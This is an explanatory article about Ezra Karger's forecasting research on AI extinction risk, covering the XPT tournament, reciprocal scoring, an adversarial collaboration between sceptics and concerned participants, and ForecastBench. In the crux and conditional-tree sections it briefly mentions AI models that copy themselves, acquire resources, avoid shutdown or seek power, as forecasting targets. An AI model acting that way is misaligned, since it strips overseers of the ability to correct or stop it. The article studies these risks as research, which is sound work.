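# Ezra Karger on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

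## Ezra Karger and how his tournament on existential risk worked

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict rare and distant events. Outside economics he is best known for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The XPT brought together specialists in existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival, and people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. It asked both groups to make predictions, explain them and debate them. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median contest forecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*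 that four months of discussion had moved neither side much.

### Career and funding

Karger joined the Chicago Fed as a resident scholar in 2019 and finished a doctorate in economics at the University of Chicago in 2021. Most of his economics research is unrelated to AI. The short biography in Equitable Growth's *Ezra Karger* lists his subjects as the effects of public libraries on children and of antitrust policy on economic output.

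Karger came to forecasting as a competitor and became a superforecaster in 2015. The title goes to people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, were very accurate. It comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a contest sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the top 2% each year and put them into teams the next. In 2018, Karger had the best individual score in another IARPA contest. He co-founded FRI in 2022 and works there with Josh Rosenberg and Tetlock.

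According to Karger's curriculum vitae, the Musk Foundation gave $1.5 million for the XPT in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000. It also lists grants from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, of $275,000 for planning in 2021 and about $5.5 million for forecasting research from 2022 to 2025. Karger has advised Open Philanthropy since 2023. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund also fund work to reduce risks from AI, so much of the money came from people who already took the danger seriously.

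Karger wanted superforecasters' and experts' probabilities on record even if both groups turned out to be wrong. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he pointed out that economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, while people who debate extinction in congressional hearings rarely state the probability they start from.

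### Scoring a forecast

The usual yardstick is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. (Some papers double these figures, so that the worst possible score is 2.)

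The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. Suppose she thinks rain is 80% likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Either exaggerating to 100% or hedging down to 60% would worsen it to 0.20.

None of this works for a question about 2100. A forecaster who was 40 in 2022 would be 118 when her prize came due, and if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to pay or collect it. If humanity survived, the scores would barely separate the two camps. A forecast of 3% would score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.000014, a difference much smaller than the effect of luck on any ordinary question.

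Questions about policy have a different problem, because nobody observes what would have happened if the government had chosen otherwise. Asking for two conditional forecasts does not solve this. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in a year without one, because governments impose mandates when the epidemic is bad.

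### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward answers to both kinds of question. It runs as follows.

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Each forecaster submits a number, f.
3. The organisers find the median, m, of the other team's numbers.
4. They pay each forecaster by closeness to that median, for example according to −(f − m)².

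If the other team's median is 3%, a forecast of 2% loses 0.0001 and a forecast of 7% loses sixteen times as much. The organisers can pay forecasters within days, even when the question concerns the next century.

The formula does not include the true answer. A forecaster maximises her expected payment by submitting her best guess of m, the other team's median, so she reports her honest view only if she expects that median to match it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if people cannot confer but expect each other to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

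Karger and his co-authors imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone. They would no longer settle on the first two if Bob and Charlie knew that at least one player always does the work, and if all three expected careful work to lead to the same figure. The method therefore depends on forecasters with reputations to protect.

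The paper also sets out a formal model. Each forecaster spends effort to get a noisy but unbiased reading of the truth, and cares both about being right (with weight α) and about the prize for matching the others (with weight π). Her best forecast is then a weighted average:

f = α/(α + π) × (her estimate of the truth) + π/(α + π) × (her estimate of the others' average)

As long as everyone's reading is unbiased, the two estimates coincide and she reports what she believes. A bigger prize also gives her a reason to put in more effort. But if she thinks the others are too high by some amount b, her best response under the same formula is to raise her own forecast by π/(α + π) × b, and a bigger prize makes this distortion worse. If both teams share a bias that neither notices, they will win prizes for agreeing on a wrong forecast. Rewarding her for matching a team that knows little about the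 subject is just as bad, because she would have to guess what uninformed people will say.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can go wrong: forecasters may expect bias in the other team, hold private information, slack off, or collude. On private information, they calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. For the other three problems, they rely on anonymity, monitoring and choosing people with good track records. A good record on elections and oil prices is some protection against bias on those subjects, but it is much harder to know whether it protects against a shared bias about AI in 2100.

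### Two tests of the method

In the paper's experiment, 1,479 members of the public took an online survey in early June 2021, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. They forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters most closely, and a control group was only entered in a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

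| Condition | People | Error of central forecast | Error across full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery only | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are medians, standardised against the control group, and lower is better. On the central forecast, which was the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as a prize for accuracy (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the lottery. On the full range of forecasts, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, it did slightly worse than the accuracy prize, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

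The conditions were favourable, because the questions resolved in under four weeks, public data existed for all of them, and the superforecasters whom people were trying to match were in fact the most accurate group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people will work as hard to match an accurate panel's forecasts as to predict actual outcomes. It does not show whether any panel is accurate on questions about the far future.

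For the second test, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating US deaths from COVID-19. They forecast deaths as things stood, then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, assuming it took effect immediately. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, more than 40,000. Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but the high place of the stay-at-home order fits less well.

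The median forecast of total deaths for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by late September. Two independent teams can agree closely and still misjudge the situation. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

### The plan for a tournament

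In March 2022, a few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described how a tournament on existential risk should work in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They proposed pairing questions that resolve within a few years with reciprocal scoring on questions that do not, and they assigned the method four tasks.

The simplest they called shadowing. Whenever forecasters answer a long-run question, they also predict the other team's answer, and so get feedback at once.

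The next step was to find better questions. A team draws a tree of events leading to a disaster, and a panel of superforecasters makes forecasts that show how much each branching event matters. The measure, called an "Evidence Ratio", is the gap between the average forecast if event A happens and the average forecast if it does not, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each branch. In the paper's invented example, strong AI performance on a programming test by 2030 raises the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%. The chance is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so that event's ratio is near zero. Karger's later work calls a useful question a "crux", meaning a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the long-run risk.

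Reciprocal scoring was also to be part of a persuasion contest, the idea that gave the XPT its name. Writers would earn credit for how much their explanations improved readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens, her score falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the writer gains 0.24. If an argument moves her the wrong way, the writer loses points, however eloquent the argument is. Teams would also estimate how much particular policies reduce a risk, and predict each other's estimates.

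Karger and colleagues described their figures for how much all this might reduce the risk of extinction as "guesswork". They preferred logarithmic scoring to Brier scoring for very small probabilities. If a rare event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero gets minus infinity. They rejected penalizing underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates because that would give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they didn't believe.

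The tournament's designers thought that specialists might be better at designing the questions, but that the patient short-range forecasters who had won the earlier contests would probably win this one too. Karger is himself a superforecaster, so readers should keep that expectation in mind when reading the designers' interpretation of the results.

### Inside the XPT

The XPT had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute has published conflicting figures for the split between superforecasters and experts. A post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Volunteers applied through an online form in the spring of 2022. Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a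 third settled disagreements. Participants who worked on a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, counted as domain experts on that risk and non-domain experts on the others. The expert group also included people who study existential risk in general. One of the main disputes about the results was how well this group represented experts at large.

The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known outcomes when FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered near-term matters, such as progress on AI benchmarks by 2024, as well as outcomes by 2030, 2050 and the end of the century. For each major threat, participants estimated the probability of extinction and of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

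Participants went through four stages:

1. They forecast alone.
2. They joined a team from their own group, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise.
3. They moved into mixed teams and debated with the other group.
4. They saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

The order lets researchers compare what people thought before any discussion, after talking to their own kind, and after meeting the opposition.

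The incentives partly followed the 2022 plan. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offered prizes for persuasive reasons and held money back to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants also made separate predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and FRI paid bonuses to those who combined good predictions of others with persuasive explanations.

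Asking for the two numbers separately removes the main temptation in reciprocal scoring. An expert who thought the superforecasters were complacent could give 5% as her own forecast and 0.5% as her prediction of theirs, with no reason to lower her own. The drawback is that her own forecast for 2100 was not scored. Nor could anyone check whether an argument about 2100 had made its readers more accurate, so on the questions that mattered most, the prize for persuasion was not based on actual outcomes.

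The tournament lasted four months, and about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a comment under FRI's announcement, one participant said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that written comment threads could work for such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls.

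## Why superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI risk

At the end of the XPT, the AI specialists' median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) restates the AI medians shown in the table below. The other two rows, which cover all causes and all the experts, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results.

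| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

(At one point in the podcast by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but they are the all-cause ones.)

The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear war and biological threats, but the two groups nearly agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. The experts' greater pessimism was therefore mainly about threats that people create.

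The experts also expected advanced AI sooner, with a median date of 2046 against the superforecasters' 2060. That difference is small for forecasts that run to 2100, and the groups disagreed much more about what AI would do once it arrived. Experts gave about a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, several times its usual rate, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. When the superforecasters assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their forecasts of extinction more than quadrupled but stayed below the experts' 3%, so timing accounts for only part of the gap.

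The debate barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that nobody would ever score their forecasts for 2100. As evidence for the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern could also arise without this bias, since someone who thinks the danger lies in much more capable systems would expect an uneventful 2024. Short-run results gave neither side a reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

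### Criticisms of the tournament

Of the experts who signed up, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote afterwards that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If people worried about AI were more likely to sign up, the 3% estimate overstates what AI experts in general believe.

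Karger says in the podcast that the experts' estimate of extinction risk from all causes roughly matches earlier academic surveys. He allows that experts may be biased towards seeing danger and that superforecasters may not know enough about the subject.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences, which allows a rough check on the views of the XPT's AI specialists. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within a hundred years. The mean was about 14%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. The 5% is the figure to compare with the XPT's 3%, since both are medians. But AI Impacts also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and its question covers about two more decades.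 Allowing for both differences, the typical AI researcher who answered may have held much the same view as the typical AI specialist in the XPT. Only 17% of those invited to the 2022 round replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond to these surveys too.

Other critics doubted that the two sides had really engaged. Many experts had dropped out, and one participant, Damien Laird, described comments and messages dwindling. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Karger replies that critics can say this of any such study, so they should say how much engagement would be enough. He sees no evidence that people who still disagree after 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000. He bases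 this on the follow-up study, which FRI designed partly to test the criticism.

Participants who gave a high figure for one risk also tended to give high figures for others. Karger suggests this may reflect their beliefs about how fragile the world is or how well regulators respond to danger. If he is right, forecasts about AI risk depend partly on judgments about society, and a good forecaster would need more than expertise in machine learning.

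The most awkward finding was that the general public's estimates depended heavily on the format of the question. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they filled in the odds as "1 in X". Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers may be too high or too low. But if superforecasters' and experts' estimates were distorted equally, that would cast more doubt on the level of the estimates than on the gap between them.

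### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. FRI found the concerned participants through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

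The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The sceptics read background essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for possible cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

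The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses to AI, which governments and the public had begun to take more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

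The two groups also disagreed when the question didn't depend on whether a few people might survive in remote places. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the sceptics gave 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed about matters much broader than AI.

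The researchers found moderate evidence against the first explanation. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had. The sceptics did leave out one notable argument, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. It was the concerned group's first, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Still, it seems unlikely that the superforecasters simply hadn't heard the case for worry, since they had spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group.

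Participants in adversarial collaborations commonly keep their original views. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new experimental results to argue over, while participants in the AI risk exercise had mostly arguments.

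### The search for a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, their views should converge once the right near-term question resolves. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. The participants forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and spent longer on four questions.

A crux is useful only if it is both uncertain and important. Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, gives some event a 1% chance, and would move to 1% if it happened. If it does not happen, she should move down slightly, to 0.091%, because her present estimate has to be the weighted average of the two. Her expected shift is

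0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.02 percentage points.

The event would multiply her estimate by ten, and yet she expects to learn almost nothing from the question.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points, because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If r is the current estimate and q the estimate after an answer, the size of the change is

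D = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

The "value of information" is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely each is. They then divide it by the value of being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most anyone could learn. The imaginary sceptic's crux comes to about 1.8% of that maximum.

The sceptics' low starting estimates limit the chance they can give to large increases. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%, because her average future estimate would then exceed her present one. This partly explains the failure to find cruxes for the sceptics.

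The crux that did most to bring the groups' views closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The median sceptic gave this conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

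To measure the effect, Rosenberg and colleagues formed all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant and looked at the pair in the middle. The sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found the capabilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If it did not, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Averaged over the two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, the gap of 22.7 points would shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

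Most of that convergence comes from the case in which nothing alarming turns up and the worried become less worried. An evaluator could resolve the question as a yes before it closes on 31 December 2030, but it can't be resolved as a no, which would bring the pair closer together, until that date.

The two groups also expected different evidence to change their minds. Among the near-term questions, the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried by 2030, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. If the researchers did so, the median sceptic's forecast would not change, and on average, learning the answer would widen the gap between the groups. Whether US economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group.

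The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% to 15% world economic growth in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some thought a booming economy would prove that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove that powerful AI had arrived.

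These conditional forecasts may not be very stable. One question was about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%, above their starting estimate. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

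### Conditional trees

Some of the candidate questions came from another FRI project, on a method called conditional trees. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tree as a simplified network of informative forecasting questions. An interviewer asks an expert to name an earlier event that would change her estimate of some distant outcome. The expert estimates the chance of the event, and the chance of the outcome if the event happens and if it does not. Each answer becomes a branch, and she can then say what would matter next on that branch. The researchers turn the events into precise questions, collect forecasts and rank the questions by value of information.

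According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the AI study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The distant outcome was AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Two of the four most informative indicators were whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030 and whether, by 2050, anyone would shut down an AI system because it had sought power. The public can answer some of the study's questions on Metaculus.

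The interviews produced 75 questions. When eight superforecasters made the conditional forecasts, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is good evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces more informative questions than picking topics people already argue about, though it comes from only eight people. The new questions could still leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because the popular questions may have been nearly uninformative.

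### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The researchers asked whether AI would cause extinction, a 50% fall in population, or a drop in people's ratings of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
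| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this span | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

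The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. A "long tail" of important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical skills may lag behind its mental ones. Societies may also choose not to use what they build. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The survey widened the definition of harm along with the time span, so these answers reflect more than the disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous that Karger describes in the podcast. Even before 2100, the wider definition cuts the gap between the two groups from a factor of about 250 to a factor of five. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a collapse in wellbeing by 2100, double the concerned group's figure, but only a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately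 cause extinction, compared with the concerned group's 12%. Many sceptics were expecting a different kind of disaster, and any forecast for the year 3023 is little more than a guess.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of the fourth explanation but did not test it systematically. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continents.

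One concerned participant observed that each side thinks the other's predicted outcome would require many things to happen together. If five independent things, each with even odds, must all go wrong for humanity to die out, the chance of extinction is about 3%. The same calculation gives survival about a 3% chance if five such things must all go right for humanity to survive. This arithmetic doesn't show which outcome to treat as the default.

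The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments under the FRI summary, one reader objected that this is a difference in worldview only if they reason that way about other subjects too. If they do it only for AI, it might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent is against them. The first reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record strongly suggests this one is too weak. That is a fair reason not to be confident in 20%, but the sceptics' record comes from questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody knows how far into the future such skill extends.

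### Karger's advice

In the podcast, Karger suggests that people check whether a decision holds up under both groups' forecasts, and he does not say which group to trust. Suppose a safety measure would cut AI extinction risk by a tenth. That is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points at the experts' 3%, and 0.038 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government that would pay for a reduction of 0.01 points should go ahead whichever group is right. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took a similar view, writing that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the measure were so expensive that only a reduction of at least 0.1 points would justify it, the government would have to decide which group to believe.

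## Forecasts checked against what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could begin to compare both groups' forecasts with events. On four questions, AI did much better than most participants had expected. Three were about scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, using figures from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

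| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts came closer. The four outcomes are related, because anyone who misjudged how quickly language models would improve was likely to miss all four. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Counting them as a single surprise reduces that ratio to about 2.5, which is some reason to listen to the experts on AI, but not an overwhelming one.

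The experts' advantage disappears over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI milestones made up only about a tenth of the questions, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters on some of the others. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

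In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field, as specialists usually are, at a time when progress happened to be fast. Four closely related outcomes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

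Many of the remaining questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This helps explain why individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. The participants did have skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

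FRI also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the most accurate short-run forecasters would not favour either side of the argument about extinction.

Karger had expected something like this, predicting in the 2024 podcast by Rodriguez and Harris that the results would be "muddled", with the experts perhaps ahead on AI. He said an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start, so people who disagree about 2100 may make similar forecasts for the next two years. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups disagree more sharply on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

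### Later forecasts of AI progress

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

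Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. METR measures how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score was 94% by September.

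AI researchers did not always forecast well. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list of famous mathematics problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores too literally. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise quickly. These explanations fit the XPT results, where extending a trend was hard to beat, but a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend.

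Todd chose the comparisons in his review, some of the forecasts were informal, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so the review is not a neutral tournament. The errors he lists are still large, mostly in one direction, and mainly about what AI can do and how much money it earns. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The XPT groups disagreed mainly about AI's effects on the world, and results on mathematics tests provide little evidence about those.

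### How ForecastBench works

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark begun in 2024 that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method as of October 2025. Every two weeks, FRI releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of political violence and Wikipedia. One asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are "market questions", which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

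All the questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model's training data can contain the answers. If researchers tested a model on past events, its training data might include the outcomes, and its score would then partly measure memory.

The difficulty is that forecasters answer different questions. A model that joins in 2026 has never faced the questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, and a raw Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) depends heavily on how hard the questions were. FRI therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due:

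adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and the event happens. Her raw score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so her adjusted score is −0.07 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives 90% when the market gives 95%, and that event happens too. His raw score of 0.01 is much better than hers, but his adjusted score is worse, at +0.0075, because he did worse than the market on an easy question. FRI later adds a constant so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

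Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. Superforecasters can then be compared with newer AI models through a chain of older ones. For example, if superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on shared questions, and a newer model later beats the older one by 0.02, the implied superforecaster lead over the newer model is 0.01. Each link adds some error, so the comparison with people becomes less certain as the chain gets longer.

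### From 2024 to parity

In the first results from 2024, superforecasters ranked first and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

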